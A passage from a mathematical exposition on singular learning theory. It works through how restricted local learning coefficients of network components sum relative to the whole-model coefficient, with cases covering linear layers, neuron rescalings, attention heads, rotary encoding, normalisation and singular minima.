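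The gap between the sum of the restricted values and the whole-model value grows with depth. Suppose N linear layers of width d all hold invertible matrices. Changing any one layer while the others are frozen can move the product in all d² directions, so each restricted value is d²/2. The whole-model value is also d²/2, because the product is a single d × d matrix, so the restricted values sum to N times the whole-model value. Each neighbouring pair of layers has its own matrix C, which makes (N − 1)d² shared directions. For ten layers of width 100, the sum is 50,000 and the whole-model value is 5,000. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that a linear layer of this kind adds no effective parameters, by which they mean twice the local learning coefficient. It still adds d²/2 to the sum of the restricted values.

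Aoyagi's theorem gives the exact learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any widths. Lau and colleagues point out that this is the global coefficient, the smallest of the local values among the global minima, and *From Global to Local* (2025) adds that the theorem does not identify the minima that attain it. In the network with widths 10, 3, 10, every global minimum has the same local value, 25.5. The target matrix has rank 3 and there are only three hidden activations, so both factors must have rank 3, and any two such factorisations differ only by some invertible matrix C. If the target matrix had rank 2, some global minima would have hidden layers of lower rank than others, so they would not all be related in this way.

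### Neurons

A nonlinearity between the layers removes most of this freedom. A ReLU neuron returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the effect. No other mixing of the hidden neurons is possible in general, so C must be diagonal instead of a full matrix, which leaves one direction per neuron.

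Whether that direction counts towards the gap depends on the partition. If the components are layers, a neuron's incoming weights belong to one component and its outgoing weights to the next, so each neuron adds 1/2 to the gap, and a hidden layer of 50 neurons adds 25. If each component is a single neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights, the rescalings lie inside the components and add nothing. A neuron that is inactive on every training input adds nothing even when the components are layers. Small changes to its incoming weights don't activate it, and its outgoing weights are multiplied by zero, so both sets of weights can vary independently without changing the network's output on the training inputs, and the rescaling is not a shared direction.

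Other activation functions allow different rescalings. If a neuron squares its input, multiplying its incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c² leaves the network's output unchanged. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses this to count the independent directions in a network with d inputs, K squaring neurons, p outputs and no biases. Each neuron has d + p weights but contributes only d + p − 1 independent directions, so λ = K(d + p − 1)/2. The formula assumes that the neurons' weights are in general position and that there are too few neurons to produce every quadratic function. With ten inputs, four neurons and five outputs, λ is 28. The input layer has 40 weights and a restricted value of 20, and the output layer has 20 weights and a restricted value of 10. The restricted values add up to 30, which exceeds λ by 2, or 1/2 for each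 neuron.

Many recent language models use SwiGLU layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies a linear function of the input by a nonlinear gate. The gate has no rescaling of its own, but scaling the linear factor up and the unit's outgoing weights down by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) lists this rescaling among those for transformers. The rescaling again gives one direction per unit that is shared between the matrix for the linear factor and the output matrix.

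Two ReLU neurons have directions beyond their rescalings if they are active on exactly the same training inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues call such neurons synchronised. A synchronised pair acts as a linear layer of width 2 that switches on and off as a unit, so any invertible 2 × 2 matrix near the identity can mix the two neurons, and the outgoing weights can reverse the mixing. The pair has four directions, which are the two rescalings and two that each add a small multiple of one neuron's incoming weights to the other's. A block of k synchronised neurons has k² directions. Twelve neurons have 12 directions if no two are synchronised, 48 if they form three blocks of four, and 144 if all are synchronised. With layers as components, these contribute 6, 24 and 72 to the gap.

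Bushnaq and colleagues restrict the mixing matrices to non-negative entries so that no neuron wrongly switches on or off. The restriction is unnecessary for small changes if no neuron's input is exactly zero on the training data, because a small enough change then does not switch any neuron on or off.

The new directions are still shared when each component is a single neuron. Adding a multiple of the second neuron's incoming weights to the first neuron's changes the first component, and the second neuron's outgoing weights have to change to compensate. With this partition, a synchronised block of k neurons contributes (k² − k)/2.

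These counts hold only if each block's incoming weights are linearly independent and its outgoing weights are too. Otherwise some of the k² directions may lie inside one matrix, as in the network with widths 3, 10, 3. To avoid counting such directions twice, Bushnaq and colleagues replace k with the dimension of the space that the inputs to the block's neurons span over the data. They do not expect neurons in real models to be exactly synchronised. If two neurons differ on only a few examples, mixing them raises the loss slightly, and the direction counts as degenerate only if the tolerance exceeds that increase.

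### The two products in an attention head

For each token, an attention head multiplies the activation vector x by three matrices to obtain a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x, each with d_head entries. The score between token m's key and token n's query is their dot product,

x_mᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q x_n.

A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values with these weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the model's width.

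The four matrices affect the output only through the products W_KᵀW_Q and W_O W_V. As the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes, replacing W_Q by SW_Q and W_K by (Sᵀ)⁻¹W_K leaves every score unchanged for any invertible matrix S with d_head rows and columns. The value and output matrices have the same freedom, with their own invertible matrix. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that if the matrices have full rank, the first derivative of each product is zero on a d_head²-dimensional space of directions.

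The language model that Wang and colleagues measured has width 256 and d_head = 32, so each product has 1,024 shared directions. Each of a head's four matrices has 32 × 256 = 8,192 weights. If there is no other degeneracy, each matrix has a restricted value of 4,096, for a sum of 16,384, while the whole head has a restricted value of (32,768 − 2,048)/2 = 15,360. Splitting the head into its four matrices therefore adds 1,024 to the sum, or 512 for each product. Treating the head as one component adds nothing, because both exchanges then lie inside it.

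For a fixed model width E, the number of these directions falls as the number of heads H rises. Each head has size E/H, so each kind of product has H × (E/H)² = E²/H directions per layer. At width 256, a single head would have 65,536 of them for its queries and keys, while eight heads have 8,192 in total.

Morrow's experiments support the full-rank assumption, at least for a small model. Morrow trained a network to predict the characters of Shakespeare's text under four settings of the training method, and neither the query nor the key matrices lost rank in any of them.

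A bias on the keys adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query, which doesn't change the softmax. Morrow found numerically zero gradients for this bias in training with every optimiser used. It is a free weight inside one component, so it adds no gap. A bias on the values passes through the average unchanged because the attention weights sum to 1. After multiplication by W_O, it has the same effect as a bias on the layer's output, so raising one and lowering the other to match leaves the outputs unchanged. If the output bias belongs to a component outside the heads, each head shares d_head directions with that component. With eight heads of size 32, that makes 256 directions per layer and a gap of 128, even when every head is a single component.

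### Rotary encoding and grouped queries

Most current language models encode the positions of tokens by rotating their queries and keys. In this scheme, called rotary encoding, the d_head entries form d_head/2 pairs, and each pair turns at its own speed as the position increases. If R is the rotation for one step, the score becomes

x_mᵀ W_Kᵀ Rᵗ W_Q x_n, with t = n − m.

A matrix Rᵗ now stands between the two matrices that used to cancel. Suppose we replace W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by BW_K. Since W_Q and W_K have full rank, the scores stay the same only if BᵀRᵗA = Rᵗ for every distance t. At t = 1 this gives Bᵀ = RA⁻¹R⁻¹. Substituting this at t = 2 gives RA⁻¹RA = R², and therefore RA = AR. So A must commute with R, and B is (Aᵀ)⁻¹ as before.

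Few matrices commute with R. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, the eigenvalues of R are distinct, so a matrix that commutes with R must multiply each eigenvector of R by a factor. If A is real, it therefore maps each pair's plane to itself, rotating and scaling it. That leaves two free numbers per plane, or d_head in total, instead of d_head². For d_head = 32, the query-key product has 32 shared directions instead of 1,024, and splitting the head adds 16 to the sum instead of 512. The value-output product still adds 512, because no rotation separates W_O from W_V. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for transformations that make a model easier to compress, considers only rotations and so finds one free angle per plane. It treats the query-key freedom as too small to help and leaves it unused.

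Another common change is grouped-query attention, where several heads have their own queries but share one key matrix and one value matrix. A change S in the shared keys requires the same compensating change in the queries of every head in the group. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* describes this tie for simple rescalings, and Morrow describes it for general matrices. The count of d_head², or d_head with rotary encoding, therefore applies to each group instead of each head. A change in the shared value matrix also requires a compensating change in the output weights of every head in the group.

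Morrow illustrates the effect with the dimensions of Llama-2-70B, a language model with 64 query heads per layer in eight groups and d_head = 128. The table extends the calculation to the value and output matrices. It gives the gap per layer when each head's query and output matrices, and every key and value matrix, are separate components.

| Attention layer | Query-key directions | Value-output directions | Gap |
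|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Rotary encoding | 8,192 | 1,048,576 | 528,384 |
| Grouped queries | 131,072 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Both | 1,024 | 131,072 | 66,048 |

Llama-2-70B has both, so more than 99 per cent of the directions in the last row come from the values and outputs.

Grouping reduces the number of shared directions but makes the remaining ones harder to contain within one component. In a plain attention layer, treating each head as one component is enough. In a grouped layer, eight heads share each key matrix. Even if we assign the matrix to one head, the other seven still have to change when it does, so the direction remains shared unless a single component contains the whole group.

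### Directions shared between heads

Plain attention heads can share directions too. Bushnaq and colleagues consider two heads in the same layer with identical attention patterns on the training data. Both heads average the same tokens with the same weights, so together they act as one linear map through 2d_head hidden activations. The value matrices can apply any invertible mixing to these activations if the output matrices undo it, which gives (2d_head)² = 4d_head² directions. Of these, 2d_head² mix activations within each head. The other 2d_head² add some of one head's value vectors to the other's.

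A direction of this second kind changes the value matrix of one head and the output matrix of the other, so the heads share it even when each head is treated as a single component. Two heads of size 32 have 2,048 such directions, and the sum of their restricted values exceeds the value of the pair by 1,024. The heads' attention patterns agree only while the queries and keys stay fixed, but the minimum is still smooth and the half-rank formula applies as long as the loss rises quadratically when either head's pattern changes.

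A transformer's layers are also connected through the residual stream, a running vector for each token. Each head computes its queries, keys and values from this vector and adds its output back to the stream. The embedding supplies the first vector, and the final matrix turns the last one into predictions. If we multiply everything that enters the stream by an invertible matrix C, and every matrix that acts on the stream by C⁻¹ on the input side, the network's outputs stay the same because only the coordinates of its internal vectors have changed. At width 256, C has 256² = 65,536 independent entries, which contribute 32,768 to the gap.

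Because each layer adds its output to the vector it received, the same C must apply throughout the network, so the number of these directions does not grow with depth as it does in a stack of linear layers. Moving along one of them changes nearly every component at once: the embedding, all the heads, any other layers and the final matrix. Combining a few components does not remove these directions, but freezing the embedding does if the token vectors span the stream, because C must then be the identity.

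Normalisation limits the choice of C. RMSNorm divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries before a layer uses it, so C must preserve lengths, which means it must be orthogonal. This leaves 256 × 255/2 = 32,640 independent directions, which contribute 16,320 to the gap. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, note that the orthogonal symmetry holds strictly only with RMSNorm, and that a network with LayerNorm must be rewritten first. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries. If the network isn't rewritten, C can be any orthogonal matrix that leaves the all-ones vector unchanged, because such matrices preserve the mean as well as the length. These matrices form a family of 255 × 254/2 = 32,385 dimensions.

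RMSNorm usually multiplies each entry of its result by a learned gain. Raising one gain and shrinking the corresponding column of every matrix that uses the result by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so at width 256 each normalisation layer has another 256 shared directions. Each direction changes both a gain and the matrices that follow, so together they contribute 128 to the gap if the gains are treated as a separate component.

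### Normalisation and biases

The data can create degenerate directions that the architecture alone does not. Chun studies a single linear layer Wx with m outputs and d inputs, trained by squared error on targets that some setting of W fits exactly. Chun proves that the local learning coefficient is md_s/2 if the inputs span only d_s dimensions. Any change in W that sends all the inputs to zero leaves the loss unchanged, and there are m(d − d_s) such directions. Bushnaq and colleagues count similarly for hidden layers, where every linear dependence among a layer's activations adds one degenerate direction for each neuron in the next layer.

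LayerNorm creates one dependence of this kind. After it subtracts the mean, the entries of every vector sum to zero. Adding the same number to all the weights in one row of W then has no effect, so d_s = d − 1 and the coefficient falls by m/2. RMSNorm puts the vectors on a sphere, which spans the full space, so the coefficient stays the same. In Chun's experiments with four outputs, LayerNorm lowered the estimate by about the predicted 2 at input widths from 6 to 18, while RMSNorm hardly changed it. The drop also followed m/2 as the number of outputs varied, except at ten outputs, where the sampler failed.

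A further test confirmed that the estimate depends on the span of the inputs. Chun placed inputs with five entries on curved four-dimensional surfaces: a paraboloid, a hyperboloid and a saddle. The estimates stayed within 0.15 of the value for unrestricted inputs. On a flat four-dimensional sheet through the origin, the estimate fell by 2.11, against a predicted drop of 2.

The directions that LayerNorm frees here all lie within a single matrix, W. Chun argues that they remain free in a deep network, because moving W along them leaves Wx unchanged, so later layers receive the same vectors. Like weights with no effect on the loss, these directions do not add to the gap.

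The inputs may instead lie on a hyperplane that does not pass through the origin, as softmax outputs do because their entries sum to 1. Such inputs still span all d dimensions, so they create no degenerate directions in a layer without a bias. But if the layer computes Wx + b, adding c_i to every weight in row i and subtracting c_i from the i-th bias leaves the output unchanged whenever the entries of x sum to 1. This gives m degenerate directions, one for each row of W, each of which changes both W and b.

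Chun tested this with five inputs, four outputs and Gaussian data moved onto the hyperplane where the entries sum to 1. The 20 weights and four biases should together have a coefficient of 12 on unrestricted inputs and 10 on the hyperplane. The estimates were 12.40 and 10.14, a drop of 2.26 compared with the predicted 2. Without the biases, the coefficient should be 10 in both cases, and the estimates were 10.38 and 10.62.

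We can also use these numbers to test the gap. Freezing b at its trained value leaves the same loss as a layer without a bias, so the restricted value of W on the sheet is 10, and Chun's estimate for it is 10.62. The restricted value of b is exactly 2, because the loss is quadratic in its four entries. The two sum to 12, 2 more than the whole-model value of 10. If we use the estimates for W and the whole layer instead, the gap is about 2.5. With the same architecture but unrestricted inputs, W and b share no direction and the gap is zero.

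Chun's LayerNorm has no learned parameters. In practice, LayerNorm often multiplies each entry by a gain g_i and adds a shift β_i, so its outputs y satisfy Σ(y_i − β_i)/g_i = 0. This tilts the hyperplane containing the outputs and can move it off the origin. If Σβ_i/g_i is zero, the hyperplane passes through the origin and the free directions stay inside the next matrix. Otherwise, moving along them requires a compensating change in the next layer's bias, and if that layer has no bias, the free directions disappear. The learned shift can therefore determine whether LayerNorm contributes to the gap between a matrix and its bias.

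For networks with several layers, Chun states a corollary that if every weight outside layer l is frozen, the normalisation before layer l lowers that layer's restricted value by m_l(d_l − d_{s,l})/2, independently of the other layers. The corollary depends on a conjecture that the frozen network reduces to the single-layer case near the minimum. Chun leaves the proof to future work, and the experiments all use single layers, so they do not test the conjecture.

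The conjecture fails if later layers discard part of the layer's output. Suppose a 10 × 10 matrix W is followed by a frozen 3 × 10 matrix of rank 3, so that only three combinations of W's ten outputs affect the loss. W's restricted value is 30/2 = 15 on unrestricted inputs and 27/2 = 13.5 after LayerNorm. The drop is 1.5, but the corollary's formula gives 5. The formula holds only if the later layers transmit every change in W's output. Even then, it implies only that the drops in the restricted values are independent. The restricted values can still sum to more than the whole-model value, because the layers may share directions of the other kinds.

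### Whether the list is complete

A known symmetry makes certain directions degenerate, but there may be others. So when the rank conditions hold, the shared directions we can identify give a lower bound on the gap. To get the exact value, we need to know that we have identified all of them.

Tran and colleagues have proved this in one sense for a single attention layer. If two such layers compute the same function on all input sequences, all their matrices have full rank, and no two heads in a layer have the same query-key product, then the layers differ only in the order of their heads and by the exchanges within each head. With rotary encoding, the query-key exchanges are limited to the rotations and scalings derived above. These conditions on the matrices hold for almost all weights. But the theorem requires the layers to agree on every possible input, and a finite data set may permit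 further changes, as identical attention patterns do. The theorem also doesn't cover several layers together, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

Graziani has a more complete result for networks whose outputs are polynomials in their weights. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of independent continuous symmetries of the architecture (the dimension of its symmetry group). Graziani calls a setting of the weights good if the derivatives of the outputs have rank d there, which means that the symmetries account for every degenerate direction. By the rank formula, the local learning coefficient is d/2 at any good setting in the interior of the permitted region. If all the real settings that produce the target are good, the global coefficient is also d/2.

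A network with four inputs, three hidden neurons that cube their input, two outputs and no biases has 12 + 6 = 18 weights. Its continuous symmetries are the rescalings of the three neurons, so d = 18 − 3 = 15 and λ = d/2 = 7.5. Every rescaling changes both layers, so the layers' restricted values are 12/2 = 6 and 6/2 = 3. These sum to 9, which exceeds λ by 1.5, half the dimension of the symmetry group. The gap is half that dimension for any partition in which every nonzero combination of the symmetry directions changes several components and no component is degenerate on its own.

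It can be hard to check whether a setting is good, but Graziani identifies two kinds of network in which it always is, provided that the target cannot be produced with idle or redundant neurons. The first kind has a single hidden layer, no wider than the input and no narrower than the output, whose neurons raise their inputs to the third power or higher. Squaring is enough if the hidden layer and the output have the same width. The example above is of this first kind. The second kind can have many layers, and all its neurons use the same power, which must exceed a threshold that rises steeply with width and depth. The theorem does not cover transformers, because the softmax is not a polynomial.

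When a setting without idle or redundant neurons is not good, the derivatives have rank r below d. Graziani proves that the local learning coefficient is then at most (d + r)/4, which is less than d/2. For d = 20 and r = 18, the bound is 9.5, whereas counting symmetries would give 10. The restricted values can also be lower at such a setting, so the dimension of the symmetry group no longer determines the gap.

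## Minima where the sum falls below the whole or equals it by accident

At a smooth minimum, the restricted values never sum to less than the whole-model value, but they can where surfaces of equally good weights cross. If the earlier network with output abx has target 0 instead of x, the loss is (ab)², which is zero along both axes. Suppose training has arrived at a = b = 0, where the axes cross. With b frozen at 0, the output is 0 for every a, so the restricted value of a is 0. The restricted value of b is 0 for the same reason. The whole-model value is 1/2, as Levine's area calculation showed, so the gap is −1/2.

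At a = b = 1, moving both weights together can keep the loss at zero, but moving either one alone cannot. At the origin, either weight can move alone without raising the loss, which rises only when both move.

Merging components does not narrow the gap here unless only one component remains. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) gives the rule that the coefficient of a product of functions of separate variables is the smallest of the factors' coefficients. The loss (w₁w₂⋯w_N)² therefore has coefficient 1/2 at the origin for any number of weights. Any component that leaves out at least one weight has restricted value 0, because the missing weight is frozen at zero, so the gap is −1/2 for every partition into two or more components.

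The same rule covers the network with output b·aʳ·xʳ, where r is at least 2. Its whole-model coefficient was 1/2 for every nonzero target. For the target 0, the loss is proportional to b²a²ʳ, and Graziani finds that the coefficient drops to 1/(2r). At a = b = 0, both restricted coefficients are 0, so the gap is −1/(2r). At a = 0 and b = 1, the whole-model coefficient is still 1/(2r), but the restricted coefficients are 1/(2r) for a and 0 for b, so the gap is zero.

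### A linear network of widths 2, 2, 2

A two-layer linear network W₂W₁x can have a negative, zero or positive gap, depending on its target. In this example, each layer is a component, both matrices are 2 × 2, the target is a matrix B of rank r, and the inputs span both dimensions. The loss is then within constant factors of the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁ − B.

The restricted values are easy to find because the product is linear in each matrix separately. With W₂ frozen, changes in W₁ can move the product in 2 × rank(W₂) independent directions, and the restricted value of W₁ is half that number, rank(W₂). Likewise, the restricted value of W₂ is rank(W₁). At minima where both matrices have rank r, the sum is 2r.

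| Rank of target | W₁ | W₂ | Sum | Whole-model value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 | −3/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

For r = 2 the minimum is smooth, and the whole-model value is half the four entries of the product.

For r = 1 we can choose coordinates in which B, W₁ and W₂ all have a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. After a small change in the weights, let the product have top row (1 + p, q) and bottom row (s, t), so that the loss is p² + q² + s² + t². The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, which we can call D₁ and D₂. Hence

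(1 + p)t − qs = D₁D₂.

This gives t in terms of the other quantities, and the loss lies between two constant multiples of

p² + q² + s² + (D₁D₂)².

To first order, p is the sum of the changes in the two top left entries, and each of the other four quantities depends on a different single entry. For q this entry is in W₁, for s it is in W₂, and for D₁ and D₂ it is the bottom right entry of each matrix. The five quantities can therefore serve as independent coordinates. By the addition rule, the three squares contribute 3/2 and the last term contributes 1/2, for a total of 2.

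For r = 0, the weights with zero loss are those with W₂W₁ = 0. They form several surfaces through the origin, one for each rank k of W₁. Requiring rank k imposes (2 − k)² independent conditions on W₁, and W₂ must then send a k-dimensional space to zero, which imposes 2k more. The total is 4, 3 or 4 conditions for k = 0, 1 or 2. The coefficient is 3/2 at smooth minima on the k = 1 surface, some of which lie arbitrarily close to the origin. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list as a basic property that the coefficient at a minimum is at most its value at minima arbitrarily close by, so it is at most 3/2 at the origin. They also prove that the lowest coefficient in a deep linear network is half the smallest number of conditions, so the coefficient at the origin is exactly 3/2.

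Two published formulas give the same numbers. The first, by Aoyagi and Watanabe, is for two-layer linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) quotes their values for three equal widths d and a zero target as 3d²/8 if d is even and (3d² + 1)/8 if d is odd, which gives 3/2 for d = 2. The second, from *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025), is for linear networks of any depth with a bias in every layer. Without the bias term, it gives 3/2, 2 and 2 for the three targets.

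The formulas have a simple structure. With m outputs and n inputs, the whole-model value at these minima is

r(m + n − r)/2 + the value of a leftover block.

The first term is half the dimension of the surface of m × n matrices of rank r. The leftover block is a linear network with every width reduced by r and a target of 0. For r = 1 in the table, this block is the term (D₁D₂)², which has the same form as the two-weight loss (ab)². Since the restricted values sum to r(m + n)/2, the gap is r²/2 minus the value of the leftover block.

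This explains the zero in the middle row. Both matrices can change p, so the sum counts it twice, which adds 1/2. Neither matrix alone can change D₁D₂, so the sum leaves it out, which subtracts 1/2. These errors cancel even though the layers share a direction and the leftover weights affect the loss only jointly, so again a zero gap does not show that components are independent. Counting ranks of the Jacobian at the trained weights would give a gap of ½(2 + 2 − 3) = 1/2, because the leftover block contributes nothing to the Jacobian there.

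Exact cancellation is rare, but in wider networks the gap can be close to zero. With three widths of 100, the gap is −35.5 for a target of rank 46 and 51 for rank 47, while the whole-model value is about 4,600 for both.

The gap also varies among minima that compute the same function. If W₁ has rank r₁ and W₂ has rank r₂, the argument for r = 1 extends to give

gap = r₁r₂/2 − the value of the idle block.

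The idle block is a zero-target linear network with n − r₁ inputs, m − r₂ outputs and h − r₁ − r₂ + r hidden dimensions, the ones neither layer uses, where h is the hidden width. In the 2, 2, 2 network with target 0, the gap is −3/2 if both matrices are zero, −1/2 if one is zero and the other has rank 1, 0 if one is zero and the other is invertible, and 1/2 if both have rank 1.

Minima with the same whole-model value can have different gaps. The network with widths 10, 3, 10 had a gap of 4.5 for a target of rank 3. Suppose its target has rank 2 instead. If both matrices have rank 2, one hidden dimension is idle, and the idle block has eight incoming and eight outgoing weights with loss |u|²|v|². The product rule gives this block the value 4, so the gap is 2 − 4 = −2. If W₁ has rank 3 and W₂ has rank 2, no hidden dimension is idle and the gap is 3. The whole-model value is 22 at both minima,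 but the restricted values sum to 20 at the first and 25 at the second.

Aoyagi shows that adding biases to every layer raises the whole-model value by half the number of outputs, because the output bias can absorb the effect of all the others. In a two-layer network, the hidden bias still has its own restricted value, rank(W₂)/2, so the gap rises by that amount and is unchanged when W₂ is zero.

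### One component above the whole

At a smooth minimum, the whole-model value is also at least as large as each restricted value. This can fail at a singular minimum as well. Consider a network with one input and four hidden neurons that square their inputs. The incoming weights are x, y, z and t, and the output weights are constants, 1, 1, 1 and −1. If the target is 0, the loss is proportional to

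(x² + y² + z² − t²)².

Let the trained weights be at the origin, with x, y and z as one component and t as the other. With t frozen at 0, the loss is ρ⁴, where ρ is the distance from the origin in x, y and z. The loss is below ε inside a ball of radius ε^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/4), so this component's restricted value is 3/4. With the other three weights frozen at 0, the loss is t⁴ and the restricted value is 1/4.

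When all four weights can vary, the loss is below ε where ρ² is within √ε of t². For a given t, this region is a spherical shell of radius about |t| and thickness about √ε/|t|, so its volume is about 4π|t|√ε. Integrating from t = −1 to t = 1 gives 4π√ε. The whole-model value is therefore 1/2, which is less than one component's value of 3/4. The gap is 1/2, so the sum alone does not show that the whole is below one of its components.

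The settings with zero loss form a cone. The cone is smooth and imposes one condition everywhere except at its tip, so the value at those points is 1/2. Some of them lie arbitrarily close to the tip, so the tip's value is at most 1/2. The slice t = 0 contains none of these other minima, because it meets the cone only at the tip. If we froze t at 0.1, the slice would contain a sphere of zero loss with radius 0.1, and the restricted value of x, y and z at each point on the sphere would be 1/2. The sphere shrinks as t goes to zero, and at t = 0 it becomes a single point and the restricted value jumps to 3/4.

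In algebraic geometry the coefficient is called the real log canonical threshold. For its complex counterpart, the threshold of a slice never exceeds that of the whole. This kind of rule is called inversion of adjunction, and *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (2026) notes that the real version lacks it. In the example, x² + y² + z² = 0 has no real solutions other than the origin, but it has other complex ones, such as (1, i, 0). The complex slice therefore contains other zeros near the origin, which lower its threshold to 1/2. *On real log canonical thresholds* (2007) had already pointed out that a function's real and complex thresholds can differ. Mathematicians have studied the complex threshold far more, but results about it do not automatically carry over to networks.

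A component's local learning coefficient cannot exceed the whole network's if the outputs are linear in that component's weights when all other weights are frozen. The component's coefficient is then half the rank of its own block of the Hessian, while the whole network's is at least half the rank of the full Hessian. Every layer of a deep linear network meets this condition. The example does not, because its output is quadratic in x, y and z.

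### Partial products in deep linear networks

The set of weights with which a linear network computes a given function is usually not a smooth surface. Shewchuk and Bhattacharya, in *The Hierarchy of Manifolds in a Stratification*, divide it by rank into smooth pieces of different dimensions. With two layers, the ranks of the two matrices and of their product determine all the local learning coefficients. With more layers, we also need the ranks of the partial products, such as W₂W₁ and W₃W₂.

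If the layers after W_i multiply to A and the layers before it multiply to C, a change δ in W_i changes the network's product by AδC. The layer's restricted value is therefore rank(A) × rank(C)/2.

For the whole-model value, compare two minima of a three-layer network in which every width is 3 and the target is 0:

- At the first minimum, W₁ moves coordinate 1 to position 3 and drops the others, while W₂ and W₃ both keep coordinates 1 and 2 and drop coordinate 3.
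- At the second, W₁ keeps only coordinate 1, W₂ keeps coordinates 1 and 2, and W₃ keeps coordinates 2 and 3.

At both minima, W₁, W₂ and W₃ have ranks 1, 2 and 2, and the product W₃W₂W₁ is zero. At the first minimum W₂W₁ is zero and W₃W₂ has rank 2, while at the second both partial products have rank 1. The restricted values of W₁, W₂ and W₃ are 3, 1 and 0 at the first minimum and 3/2, 1 and 3/2 at the second. Both sets sum to 4, but the whole-model value is 7/2 at the first minimum and 3 at the second, so the sum exceeds it by 1/2 and 1 respectively.

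The difference comes from the minima nearby. Near the second minimum, W₁ can send a small multiple of coordinate 2 to position 3, where W₂ drops it. This gives a surface of zero loss defined by only six conditions. Near the first minimum, W₃W₂ always has rank at least 2, so W₁ cannot have rank above 1 without changing the output. Every surface of zero loss there is defined by at least seven conditions.

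*From Global to Local* turns this into a general rule for networks whose widths are all equal. The rule uses the ranks of all partial products at the trained weights and considers the surfaces of zero loss on which none of these ranks is lower. The local learning coefficient is half the number of conditions imposed by the surface that imposes the fewest. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi had proved this only for the lowest value in the network, but said they expected it to hold at every minimum. The lowest value occurs, for example, where every partial product has the same rank as the target. Finding the surface requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, so *From Global to Local* used networks of only about 10,000 weights for arbitrary minima. It used networks of up to about 100 million weights for minima with the lowest value, where Aoyagi's formula suffices.

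When all the weights are zero in a network of two or more layers, every restricted value is 0, but the whole-model value is not. For layers of width 100, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's formula gives a whole-model value of 3,750 with two layers, 2,750 with ten, and 2,525 with any number above 100. Setting all the weights to zero in a network of ten invertible layers of this width therefore lowers the whole-model value from 5,000 to 2,750 and changes the gap from 45,000 to −2,750.

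In any network, the coefficient is at most half the number of conditions. Linear networks reach this bound, which is why Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call them "mildly singular". In other networks, the coefficient can be well below it. For example, the output b·aʳ·xʳ with target 0 vanishes on surfaces that each impose one condition, so the bound is 1/2, but the coefficient is 1/(2r).

### Bounds and exact values for other networks

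For networks with nonlinear activations there is no comparable exact formula. Kurumadani derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer, including at singular minima, which an earlier formula of his did not cover. Suppose that the target needs h* hidden units, that the network has e extra units whose weights are all zero, and that the activation function is zero at zero, as tanh is. Changing only one layer's weights then cannot change the output through the extra units. With n inputs and m outputs, and under Kurumadani's independence conditions, the layers' restricted values are nh*/2 and mh*/2. The whole-model value is their sum plus the extra units' contribution. The gap is therefore minus that contribution, and an upper bound on the contribution limits how negative the gap can be.

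Kurumadani explains the bound as a rule for choosing items of different sizes. The sizes are the powers that appear in the activation function's Taylor series at zero, which for tanh are 1, 3, 5 and so on. With one input, there are m items of each size, and with more inputs there are more. The smallest items are chosen first, and fractions of items are allowed. The sizes of the chosen items can total at most ne, the number of incoming weights of the extra units, and at most me items can be chosen, where me is the number of outgoing weights of those units. The contribution is at most half the number of items chosen.

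For tanh with one input and one output, one extra unit gives a total of 1, which covers one item, so the bound is 1/2. Two extra units cover one item that requires 1 and a third of an item that requires 3, so the bound is 2/3. Four extra units cover both items in full, so the bound is 1. Kurumadani notes that with a single input these values agree with Aoyagi's exact results. The gaps are therefore −1/2, −2/3 and −1. The four extra units have eight weights, but they add only 1 to the whole-model value and nothing to either restricted value.

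An extra unit can also copy an existing unit's incoming weight and have an outgoing weight of 0. In the same network, one such copy contributes only 1/4. Adjusting the original unit's weights can cancel the copy's effect to first order, which leaves a term ab², where a is the copy's outgoing weight and b is the difference between the two incoming weights. The restricted values again omit the copy, so the gap is −1/4. For tanh networks with one input, one output and up to nine extra units, Kurumadani's bound for copies is no higher than the bound for zeroed units.

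With several inputs, the bound can be too high. For a linear network with three equal widths d and target 0, the bound is d²/2, while the exact value for even d is 3d²/8. At d = 2, the bound allows a gap as low as −2, but the true gap is −3/2. Kurumadani's proof covers only the parts of the neighbourhood where a certain matrix has full rank, and the remaining parts can contain lower values.

The learning coefficient can be computed exactly when only two weights vary. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an algorithm for any loss that is equivalent, for this purpose, to a polynomial in two variables. The algorithm marks a point (i, j) in the plane for each term aⁱbʲ, attaches a quadrant extending up and to the right of each point, and takes the convex hull of the quadrants. If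 the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the coefficient is 1/δ, provided the polynomial passes a test for repeated roots along the region's edges. For a²b², the diagonal enters at (2, 2), so the coefficient is 1/2.

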